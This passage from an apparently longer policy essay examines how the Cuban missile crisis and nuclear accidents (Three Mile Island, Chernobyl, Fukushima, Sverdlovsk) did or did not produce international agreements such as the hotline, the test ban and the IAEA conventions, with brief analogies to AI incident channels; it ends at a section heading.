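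Slow messages also made it harder to explain accidents. On 27 October Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane on their own initiative, and Kennedy's advisers assumed that Moscow had ordered it. The same day another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory because of a navigational error, and both sides sent up fighters. A direct line would have let each government explain these events quickly, though the other might not have believed the explanation. October 1962 is good evidence that communications were dangerously slow, but weaker evidence that a hotline would have prevented the danger, since the two leaders settled the crisis without one.

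### An old proposal without the disarmament

The American strategist Thomas Schelling proposed a hotline in 1958. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history, a magazine editor took up the idea publicly in 1960, but American officers and diplomats reportedly disliked the thought of a president talking to the Soviets behind their backs.

The United States proposed better communications between American and Soviet leaders in April 1962, and the Soviet Union did the same in July, according to the American history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Each government put the idea into a draft treaty on "general and complete disarmament", and the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its programme. The two sides were far from agreeing to disarm, so they did not agree on a hotline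 either.

Six weeks after the crisis, the United States submitted a paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva that listed several ways to reduce the risk of accidental war, including a direct communications link. Governments could adopt the measures together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, notes that the Soviet acceptance surprised officials in Washington, who attributed it to the crisis. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

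The idea of a hotline was therefore older than the crisis, which added urgency. The crisis seems to have persuaded Soviet leaders to accept separately a measure they had previously offered only as part of a much larger bargain. This closely fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The timing is good evidence that the crisis caused the agreement, since the two sides agreed within eight months to a proposal that had stalled for years.

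### The test ban and the problem of inspection

The test ban had a longer diplomatic history. The Soviet Union first proposed one in May 1955, but the plan also called for closing all foreign military bases, which the United States was certain to refuse. More serious talks began in 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated.

The talks ran into a dispute over inspections, as those of 1946 had. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Khrushchev often said that more than three visits a year would amount to spying. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed, and in 1962 the four countries that then had nuclear weapons carried out a record 178 tests.

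Leaving underground tests out of a ban would avoid this problem, because outsiders could detect explosions in the air without visiting the country responsible (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961. By August 1962, two months before the crisis, their governments had drafted a treaty covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, but the Soviet Union still insisted on banning every kind of test.

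According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the negotiations, both leaders called for new efforts on arms control in their messages at the end of the crisis. In December Khrushchev offered to accept a few inspections a year, thinking that an American negotiator had asked for only two to four. The negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten, and the talks stalled again. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer but said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

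Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished in ten days. They worked from the draft of August 1962 and had two clauses to settle. The Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw. The three governments signed on 5 August, the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and it entered into force on 10 October.

The crisis probably brought the test ban treaty forward, though the case for calling it the main cause is weaker than for the hotline. Khrushchev had refused a limited ban before the crisis and accepted a very similar text nine months after it, which suggests that the crisis mattered a good deal. But the public had been protesting about radioactive fallout for years, and Kimball and Boese name this pressure alongside the crisis. Both countries had also just finished large series of atmospheric tests, and the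 Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China by the summer of 1963.

### Why a narrow agreement was possible

The Baruch Plan had failed partly because it required one government to take a serious risk before the other did. The hotline didn't require this of either government. If the Soviet Union had never answered a message, the United States would have lost only the money it spent on some equipment and a leased cable. Each government gained a quick way to explain its own actions, which was useful however many missiles the other was building. They did not have to agree on limits on weapons or trust each other to keep a promise of restraint.

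The hotline also needed no inspectors, because both sides could tell whether it was working. Operators in Washington sent a test message on even hours and operators in Moscow sent one on odd hours, usually a harmless passage about nature or the arts. To avoid exposing secret codes, the designers used Norwegian cipher machines that anyone could buy, and each country prepared the key tapes for its own messages.

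The line was cheap to run. Under the 1963 memorandum, the Soviet Union paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the section between Helsinki and London. Each country gave the other four sets of teleprinters. The line carried only written messages, although films show it as a red telephone. Written messages leave some time to think and are less likely to be mistranslated than phone calls, which require an immediate answer.

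The test ban was a bigger commitment than the hotline, because a country that cheated could gain a military advantage. But the signatories could watch for violations from a distance and keep developing weapons by testing them underground. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

These two agreements are the main evidence that rivals can cooperate on narrow measures after a near miss. The hotline is an obvious model for a US–China channel for AI incidents. But in 1962 both leaders had lived through the same emergency and knew what had gone wrong with their messages. A near miss that only one side notices, or that the two sides explain differently, might not lead to the same cooperation.

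### What leaders did with the hotline

The Soviet Union first used the line on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The message from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, bears the time 7:47 a.m. in the Johnson Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM* (1967). The State Department's *Editorial Note* calls it the first substantive message on the hotline and gives 7:59 as the time Washington received it. In 1962 a single letter had taken half a day to arrive. President Johnson replied at 8:57, promising in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* to use all his influence to end the fighting and welcoming Kosygin's assurance that he was doing the same.

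At the start of the Six-Day War, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, discovered that the hotline ended at the Pentagon and had to order a connection to the White House. The two governments exchanged about twenty messages during the war. The Americans used some of them to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean, which the Soviets might have mistaken for preparations to attack.

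Other messages raised the tension. On 10 June, with Israeli forces advancing in Syria, Kosygin threatened military action and warned of "a grave catastrophe". Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. The danger passed at least partly because Israel had taken the territory it wanted and was ready to stop, so the episode does not show that the hotline prevented a clash.

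Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, go further and call the hotline a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because ordinary diplomacy could not keep up with it. Miller cites one of their examples, an important meeting between diplomats that leaders did not take into account because news of it travelled too slowly.

In later crises leaders often used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that he helped draft a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Carter said he used it to send his toughest message as president after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The technical history also lists dangerous moments when apparently nobody used it. In November 1979 American warning systems falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack,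 and in November 1983 a NATO exercise called Able Archer made the Soviets fear a real attack.

The two governments kept improving the line. After a farmer in Finland and a bulldozer driver in Denmark had cut the original cable, the governments agreed in 1971 to add satellite circuits, which began operating in 1978. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, and in 2008 they switched to e-mail. Other pairs of countries copied the idea. France and Britain set up links with Moscow in the 1960s, the United States and China agreed on a line in 1998, and India and Pakistan agreed on one in 2004, although Miller cites a description of the Indian–Pakistani line as moribund.

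In 1987, 24 years after the hotline, the two superpowers also created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in each capital. Their permanent staff exchange notifications and can deal with problems below the level of presidents. Schelling had complained in 1984 that the hotline had led to far fewer preparations for crises than he had hoped.

### Whether the agreements led to later treaties

The Option Space, a newsletter that has examined warning shots as a route to AI agreements, suggests that the hotline and the test ban became "scaffolding" for two larger agreements, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the 1972 result of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). U.S. Mission Geneva's *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (2012) similarly calls the test ban a precursor to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In his statement of 20 June 1963, Kennedy called the hotline a "first step"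 and said he wanted broader measures to follow.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly supports this claim. Ireland had been urging the UN to act against the spread of nuclear weapons since 1958. The State Department traces the treaty to a separate initiative by Dean Rusk, the US Secretary of State, who approached NATO allies in December 1962. When the American negotiator raised the subject during the test ban talks in Moscow, Khrushchev showed no interest, and the negotiator dropped it. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, later gave both superpowers a new reason to worry. But Rusk began his initiative just after the missile crisis, and Kennedy's letter of 28 October had named proliferation as a priority. The crisis may therefore have encouraged the treaty directly, with little help from the hotline or the test ban.

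The link to SALT is weaker still. By the time those talks began in 1969, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and each country could count the other's launchers by satellite. Neither was true in 1963. The talks also produced the 1971 agreement to improve the hotline, so some of the influence went from SALT to the hotline.

The test ban may even have made a complete ban harder to achieve. Kimball and Boese argue that ending the most visible tests weakened public pressure for one. Governments did not finish negotiating a complete ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. The 1963 agreements did set a precedent by showing that the two rivals could reach a deal and keep it. That probably made later negotiators more hopeful, but there is little sign that the later treaties depended on it.

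### What the agreements left alone

The arms race continued after the test ban. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month they signed the treaty, and nuclear powers kept testing underground for three more decades. France and China refused to join, and France tested above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did greatly reduce fallout. It may also have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a little by making tests more expensive, as the historian Richard Rhodes argues in a passage quoted by the Nuclear Museum.

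| Durability test | Hotline | Limited Test Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, or with its own staff and money? | Yes. Both governments pay for equipment and crews | Yes. It is binding, though it has no inspectorate |
| Still working ten years on? | Yes | Yes |
| Used in the next emergency? | Yes, in 1967 and 1973, but not in every later crisis | Does not apply, as it is not an emergency measure |
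| Changed the conduct that matters? | Partly. Leaders exchanged messages faster, but sometimes to threaten | Partly. Its signatories moved their tests underground |
| Survived a major power's hostility or exit? | Yes | Yes, although France and China stayed out |

The fifth result is the most impressive, since both agreements outlasted the Soviet Union. Miller reported in 2020 that the hotline had operated continuously since 1963, through every change in relations between the two countries. But neither government had much to gain by abandoning a cheap line it could ignore, and the test ban left both free to build new weapons. The agreements' survival is therefore weak evidence that rivals would keep one that seriously limited what they could build.

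## Nuclear accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power has had three famous reactor accidents since governments founded the IAEA in 1957. Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no treaty. Chernobyl in 1986 led to two within five months. Fukushima in 2011 led to a voluntary plan and, four years later, a non-binding declaration. Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents rated level 7, the top of the international scale for nuclear events, so the severity of an accident clearly does not determine how much international law follows. Because the industry and the agency were the same each time, comparing the three cases makes it easier to identify the other factors involved.

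### Three Mile Island: new inspectors and no treaty

On 28 March 1979, a cooling fault in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, turned into a partial meltdown after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. The Option Space calls the release of radioactive material negligible, and nobody died at the time, but about 140,000 people left the area. Officials had contradicted one another in public, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

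President Carter appointed a commission, led by John Kemeny, that blamed people and organisations more than equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, responded with major reforms to operator training, emergency planning and the design of control rooms. Companies cancelled many planned reactors, and the NRC approved no new ones until 2012. Birkland's finding that the accident had few concrete results is therefore truer of Congress than of the regulator and the industry.

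In December 1979 the companies that ran American reactors also founded and funded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they had recognised that the actions of any one company affected all the others. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, adds a financial motive. American liability law in effect makes the operators insure one another, and he thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

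INPO sends teams to each plant to compare its work with performance objectives that the companies helped to write and have promised to meet. Under an early plan in the NRC's files, each team would have four to six members, who would also spread the best methods they found. Between visits, INPO monitors component performance, each plant's monthly power output and the number of unexpected events, as one of its staff explained in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Managers can see how their reactors compare with the rest of the industry. If reviewers find a serious enough gap, they write it up as an "area for improvement", which the company is expected to fix.

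INPO cannot fine a company or take away its licence, and the NRC remains legally responsible for safety. INPO relies on executives not wanting a poor review in front of their peers. It does not publish its plant evaluations, which makes it easier for staff to be frank but harder for outsiders to judge the results. In 1990 two members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office (1991), Congress's auditor, to examine how the NRC worked with INPO. American reactors became more reliable after 1979, but the NRC was tightening its rules over the same years, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

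Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules. In 1982 the IAEA began offering safety reviews of individual plants by Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART), and in 1983 it set up a system for reporting incidents. The teams came only when a country invited them, and the agency's safety standards remained voluntary.

The Option Space argues that no treaty followed Three Mile Island because the accident exposed faults the United States could fix alone. This is only part of the explanation, because some governments saw a gap in international rules. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA after the accident to convene a group to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency assistance. Experts met in the summer of 1982. Governments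 saw the benefits of a binding agreement but expected the negotiations to take a long time, so they settled for advisory guidelines. The IAEA issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents and exchanging information in 1985.

### From a Swedish alarm to a Soviet admission

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told its neighbours nothing. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes how Sweden found out.

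On Monday morning workers set off radiation alarms at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. Managers suspected their own reactors and evacuated non-essential staff, but found nothing abnormal inside. A research centre 200 kilometres away soon reported high readings too, as did Finland and Denmark. At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters to detect nuclear weapons tests. The mixture of radioactive substances on its latest Stockholm filter showed that a reactor had failed somewhere, and weather data showed that the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had a short list of Soviet sites that included Chernobyl.

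Tracing the accident to the Soviet Union had taken three hours, without Soviet help. Swedish diplomats in Moscow then asked the Soviet authorities, who denied knowing of any problem, according to the news report *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* (1986). Time reported that the denials lasted six hours. At 9 p.m. a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement that an accident had damaged a reactor and that the government had set up a commission. UPI (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident.

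Other governments could see the damage from Chernobyl because it was on their own soil. In the worst-affected parts of Sweden, the ground held more than a hundred times as much radioactive caesium as all past weapons tests had left there. Farmers in contaminated areas had to keep dairy cows indoors. Many of the reindeer that the Sami depended on for a living had over thirty times the permitted level of caesium in their meat. In the Soviet Union, the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people and later resettled another 210,000.

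Diplomats moved quickly after the Chernobyl explosion. Australia proposed agreements on notification and assistance in early May, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system for safe nuclear power. A week later the IAEA's governing board ordered the drafting of two treaties. Experts from 62 countries drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, and the agency's members adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October, and the assistance convention the following February.

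### What states promised in September 1986

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* addresses the Soviet silence after Chernobyl. The state responsible for an accident must notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" if the accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border in amounts that matter for safety. It must say what happened, when and where. It must then send, and keep updating, the information its neighbours need to protect people, such as the likely cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and the expected spread. Every member must keep a contact point open around the clock. The duty to notify covers military reactors as well as civilian ones.

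The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The record of the experts' final meeting, included in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that this question nearly prevented agreement. Most delegations wanted the treaty to cover every kind of nuclear accident. The American delegate said that until the previous day he had been instructed to oppose even an indirect mention of weapons. The delegates compromised on an article that says states "may" report other accidents. Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States said they would do so voluntarily. India's delegate accepted the result but complained of "congenital defects" that let some countries off while the rest had to conform.

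The treaty is also vague about when the duty begins. It doesn't define how large a release of radioactive material matters for safety, so the state that has had the accident is the first to judge whether it must notify others. The Swiss delegate wanted to require a warning to other states after any accident serious enough for a state to protect its own population. The Dutch wanted a similar rule, but neither proposal made it into the text. The treaty requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and the IAEA cannot send inspectors to check a government's account. States may opt out of binding dispute settlement when they join, and they may leave on a year's notice.

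The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires even less of its members. A state that needs help may request it from any other member or from the IAEA. A member that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Members also tell the agency what experts and equipment they could offer. Most of the detail concerns how help would work, including who directs foreign teams, who pays them and what legal protection they have.

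Neither the notification convention nor the assistance convention makes a country pay for damage it causes abroad. Luxembourg, which had a large foreign nuclear plant near its border, objected that a state could cause an accident, send help to its victims and then bill them for that help. Its delegate said his government would probably not sign the assistance convention. A year later, Luxembourg was listed as having signed the notification convention but not the assistance convention (Watanabe, *Multilateral conventions*, 1987).

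### Why five months was enough

The two blocs already belonged to the IAEA and knew its procedures, so nobody had to decide who would host the talks or whose experts to trust. Settling those questions might have taken months in the Cold War. The agency's staff also had drafts ready when the experts arrived, based on the work that had produced the guidelines of 1984 and 1985. The Australian delegate called the drafts invaluable.

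But the agency and the guidelines had both existed in 1985, when no treaty was in sight. The fallout gave governments a reason to act. Dozens of them had just tested milk and answered questions from frightened citizens without knowing what had happened, and each could imagine being affected by the next accident. Countries with nuclear industries also worried about public support. Italy's delegate said it would be hard to keep developing nuclear power without it, and several others hoped the treaties would restore confidence in the technology. The Soviet Union wanted to repair its reputation.

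The treaties also required little of governments. The American delegate was pleased that neither required extra money for the IAEA, and the Brazilian delegate noted that they had no financial implications. No government had to close a reactor, admit an inspector or accept liability. Each treaty needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Cameron, in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (1988), called the conventions a considerable achievement but thought they also showed how determined states were to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

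The low cost seems to have mattered a great deal, because the same disaster, agency and public anxiety did not produce quick agreement on more expensive proposals about who should pay for nuclear damage. At the start of 1989, existing compensation treaties covered only about a third of the world's reactors and none of the Soviet ones. Governments agreed in 1988 on a protocol to link the two main treaties, but work on that link had restarted before the accident, and the protocol did not make the Soviet Union join either treaty.

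Chernobyl almost certainly caused the two conventions of 1986. In the 1960s, the IAEA had considered a treaty on emergency assistance but gave it up as unattainable. The American delegate recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981, and said governments had not been ready until "the last few months". As with the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the disaster revived a stalled proposal, which fits Kingdon's account well.

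### Peer review without penalties

Chernobyl also led nuclear operators abroad to adopt INPO's methods. In 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like INPO, it sends teams of experienced operators to review one another's plants, collects performance data and shares lessons from accidents. Its members are companies and other operators, so it needed no treaty. Three Mile Island therefore did have an international effect, but only ten years later and because a second accident prompted it.

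Governments took longer to agree on rules for preventing accidents. The idea of a treaty on reactor safety dated from the 1960s, but most countries saw power plants as a national matter because they stay in one place. Chernobyl weakened that view. In 1990 the members of the European Community proposed a conference on nuclear safety, where the German environment minister called for a convention in 1991. By then the Soviet bloc had collapsed, and western governments were worried about the old Soviet-designed reactors in eastern Europe. Chernobyl was a main cause of the treaty that followed, though not the only one.

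About a hundred experts from 45 countries spent two years on the text. Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, the group's secretary, described the main division in an article that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA later reprinted. Countries with few or no reactors, most of them European, wanted detailed rules for the whole nuclear industry, and some wanted compulsory IAEA controls. Countries with large nuclear programmes wanted broad principles that applied only to civilian power plants on land, and they largely got them.

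Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996. Its preamble reaffirms that responsibility for safety rests with the state that has jurisdiction over a plant. Each member must have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. It must review its existing plants and make "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot bring a plant up to standard, it should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects when choosing the date.

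The drafters relied on peer review to make states comply. Every three years, each government reports on how it meets its obligations. The other members read the report, send questions and discuss it at a meeting that all members must attend. If many countries raise the same concern, that strongly suggests something needs to change, but the government faces no penalty for ignoring it. The drafters called this an "incentive" convention and argued that states' own interest in safety would work better than outside control.

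Supporters can point out that by 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined, and many governments had begun to publish their reports and their answers to questions. Three IAEA legal officials wrote in 2006 that early pessimism about the reviews had proved unfounded, though they worked for the agency that runs the meetings. The reviews have continued, and the United States published its latest report to other governments in May 2026. The title page of that report, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), lists INPO, the body that companies created in 1979, as co-author.

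It is less clear whether any of this has made reactors safer. The review meeting of April 2005 concluded that every country attending was meeting its obligations, but six years later Japan had the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl.

### Fukushima and the failed amendment

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people fled. A year earlier, Japan had told the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety that it "has ensured implementation" of the treaty. Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, judged that Japan had probably fallen short of the treaty's rules on an independent regulator and safe plant sites. He added that the treaty has no means to enforce states' legal obligations.

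Russia and Switzerland soon proposed making the IAEA's safety standards and peer reviews compulsory, and the agency put forward similar ideas. China, India and the United States rejected them as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In September 2011 all IAEA members endorsed an Action Plan on Nuclear Safety that left the reviews voluntary. National regulators did act, and nearly every country with nuclear power plants reassessed, or promised to reassess, how the plants would cope with extreme events and a long loss of power. Many added equipment as a result.

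Switzerland tried again in December 2013 by proposing an amendment to the 1994 convention. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), the new paragraph would have required states to design and build plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated land for a long time. Most of the disagreement was over a second sentence, which said that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants".

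Hibbs explains why that sentence divided the members. New reactors could mostly meet such a standard, but old ones would need major rebuilding. European governments had made operators upgrade their plants continually for years, which the operators could afford in regulated electricity markets. American plants faced more competition, and their regulator had preferred cheaper measures. American experts feared that many older reactors would have to close. Reactor vendors also watched closely, because a rule that suited one design could put a rival's at a disadvantage.

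In April 2014 two-thirds of the members present voted to call a conference on the amendment. In the months before the conference, American and Russian diplomats worked together against the proposal, even though their governments were in open conflict over Ukraine. A report on Swissinfo attributed their cooperation to shared interests, since the United States produced the most nuclear power and Russia exported the most reactors. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (The Japan Times, 2015) reports that opponents also argued the amendment would stall in national parliaments. This worry was reasonable, because three-quarters of the members would have had to ratify it, and an amendment to another nuclear treaty was still not in force ten years after its adoption.

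The one-day conference took place in Vienna on 9 February 2015. Its president, the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, told delegates that they could not reach consensus on the amendment and offered a declaration instead, which all the members present adopted. The Vienna Declaration repeats the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and for improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". Governments agreed to report on these principles at their review meetings, but the principles only "guide them, as appropriate".

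Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide in ENSI's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But in Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition*, he said that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved" and blamed the major nuclear countries for not supporting the initiative. His second statement is closer to the legal position. France's regulator also noted that the declaration added nothing to states' obligations.

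### Why Fukushima produced no new treaty

Existing treaties may explain why Fukushima led to no new ones on emergency warnings, but they don't explain the lack of new ones on prevention. The 1986 conventions already covered warnings, and few people thought the accident showed a need for more. On prevention, the accident exposed a weakness in the 1994 convention, and several governments proposed ways to correct it within months.

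Another possible reason Fukushima did not lead to binding international rules is that most of the harm stayed in Japan. Much of the radioactive material blew out over the Pacific, and no other country had to evacuate people or destroy crops on the scale that followed Chernobyl. Three Mile Island fits this explanation, since its harm was also domestic. But European countries far from Japan pressed hardest for binding rules after Fukushima, so governments can want such rules without suffering direct harm. Direct harm also does not guarantee that governments will accept them. Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, yet governments refused compulsory standards when they negotiated the 1994 convention.

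Resistance from countries with many reactors best explains why the amendment failed, since the record clearly shows who objected and why. In a similar split in the early 1990s, countries with large programmes kept detailed rules and compulsory controls out of the original convention. Binding rules did follow where governments were willing to bear the cost. In July 2014, the European Union wrote a safety objective much like the Swiss one into its own law.

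Requiring consensus strengthened this resistance. The convention allows members to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote, but the delegates in Vienna chose to proceed only if everyone agreed. Grossi warned that a split would leave the world with two systems of nuclear safety. Supporters of the amendment might have won a vote, but the country with the most reactors might then have stayed outside the new rule, so they preferred a weaker text that included that country.

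Three accidents are too few to separate these explanations completely. The Cold War was still on in 1986 but over by 2011, and Japan, unlike the Soviet Union, did not try to hide its accident from other governments. Even so, the outcomes correspond more closely to what governments had to give up than to how severe the accidents were. After Chernobyl, states quickly promised to warn each other, took eight years to agree to review each other's reports, and never agreed to let anyone else enforce safety standards. They went no further after Fukushima. As Downs would have expected, support for strong rules gave way where they began to require sacrifices from governments.

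### Did states give warning in later emergencies?

The notification convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The IAEA supports it with an emergency centre that is always open, agreed procedures and regular exercises. In 2005, governments practised exchanging information about an imaginary accident at a Romanian plant. These arrangements have probably mattered as much as the treaty's wording.

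Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the day of the tsunami. But the agency could pass on only what Japan told it, and within a week its director general flew to Tokyo to ask for more information. In April 2011 South Korea complained that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. Japan behaved far better than the Soviet Union had in 1986, but it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the treaty rather than from an open press and worldwide television coverage.

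A less encouraging case came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from spent nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident had taken place there, and no country ever gave notice of one. The amounts that reached Europe were too small to endanger health, so a government could have argued that the treaty did not apply. The Swiss and Dutch delegates had pointed out this weakness in 1986.

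The war in Ukraine has put the system to a use its drafters hardly considered. When Russian troops seized the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, Ukraine's regulator informed the IAEA the same day, and it kept sending reports on all the country's nuclear plants. In September 2022 the agency stationed staff at Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, which Russian forces had occupied in March. The fighting repeatedly cut the plant's power supply, but in the first years of the war it caused no release large enough to threaten another country. The strict duty to notify was therefore not tested, but governments relied heavily on the contacts and habits that had developed around it.

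Occupation also makes it legally unclear which state must report an accident. The convention places that duty on the state with "jurisdiction or control" over a plant. At Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine has jurisdiction and Russia has control, so the wording could oblige both to report, or allow each to leave the reporting to the other.

The assistance convention had been used earlier, when it was still new. In 1987 scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, and four people died of radiation exposure. Brazil asked for help under the convention and received it.

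### The durability test

| Response | Binding, or with its own staff and money? | Still working ten years on? | Used in the next emergency? | Changed the conduct that matters? | Survived a major power's hostility or exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (1979) | Yes. The industry pays for it | Yes | Does not apply | Probably, though its share of the credit is unclear | Does not apply, as it is a domestic body |
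| IAEA safety review teams (1982) | Yes, but plants take part only by invitation | Yes | Does not apply | Partly, where governments invite them | Not tested |
| Notification and assistance conventions (1986) | Yes | Yes | Yes, at Goiânia and Fukushima, but not in 2017 | Partly | Still in use during Russia's war in Ukraine |
| WANO (1989) | Yes. Its members pay for it | Yes | Does not apply | Probably, but it did not prevent Fukushima | Not clearly tested |
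| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Yes, without penalties | Yes | Does not apply | Partly. Japan's failings went uncorrected | Not tested by an exit |
| Action Plan (2011) | Not binding | Not as a separate plan. The IAEA moved the work into its ordinary programme | Does not apply | Partly, alongside national safety checks | Not tested |
| Vienna Declaration (2015) | No | Partly, through the review meetings | Does not apply | Unclear | Not tested |

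The evidence is weakest on whether treaties changed conduct. Hibbs thought the 1994 convention may well have raised standards around the world, but he said nobody could measure its success. Serious accidents are so rare that a few decades without one would prove little, and reactors have also become safer for reasons unrelated to any treaty.

The industry's own bodies have lasted as long as the treaties, although no law obliged companies to create them. The companies had an incentive that most states lacked, because an accident at one American plant threatened every other operator's business. Each company therefore had reason to accept inspection if its competitors did too. That incentive depends on the public and the regulator holding the whole industry responsible for one company's failure. If they blame only that company, its rivals may gain from the accident and have less reason to inspect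 one another.

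## Accidents that left little international law: Sverdlovsk and Bhopal

Chernobyl led to two treaties within five months, but two other disasters of the period led to very little international law. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands in the Indian city of Bhopal. Anyone who studied only the disasters that led to treaties would overestimate how often treaties follow.

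### An anthrax leak blamed on bad meat

Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, is an industrial city in the Urals that had 1.2 million residents in 1979. That April, people in its southern districts began to fall ill with fever, coughing and shortness of breath. Those who died usually died about three days after their first symptoms. The disease was anthrax, a bacterial infection that mainly affects grazing animals. People who catch it naturally nearly always get it through the skin, but these patients had breathed it in, which is far more dangerous.

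The Soviet military hid the cause even from local health authorities, who might have saved more lives had they known, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. Officials put up posters warning about uninspected meat and burned it at checkpoints on the roads into the city. They also offered a vaccine, and about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible received at least one dose. In 1980 Soviet journals reported that residents had caught anthrax from infected animals and meat. Soviet doctors repeated this explanation on a visit to the United States in 1988 and reported 96 cases and 64 deaths.

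The death toll is uncertain because the KGB, the Soviet security service, seized the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had used to compensate families. They left out three people whose tissue samples did not support the diagnosis and added an unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who put the toll at about 105 and an article that claimed as many as a thousand.

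Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992, as president of Russia, he told a newspaper that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the head of his own disarmament committee soon said he doubted the infection came from the military site.

### How scientists traced the plume

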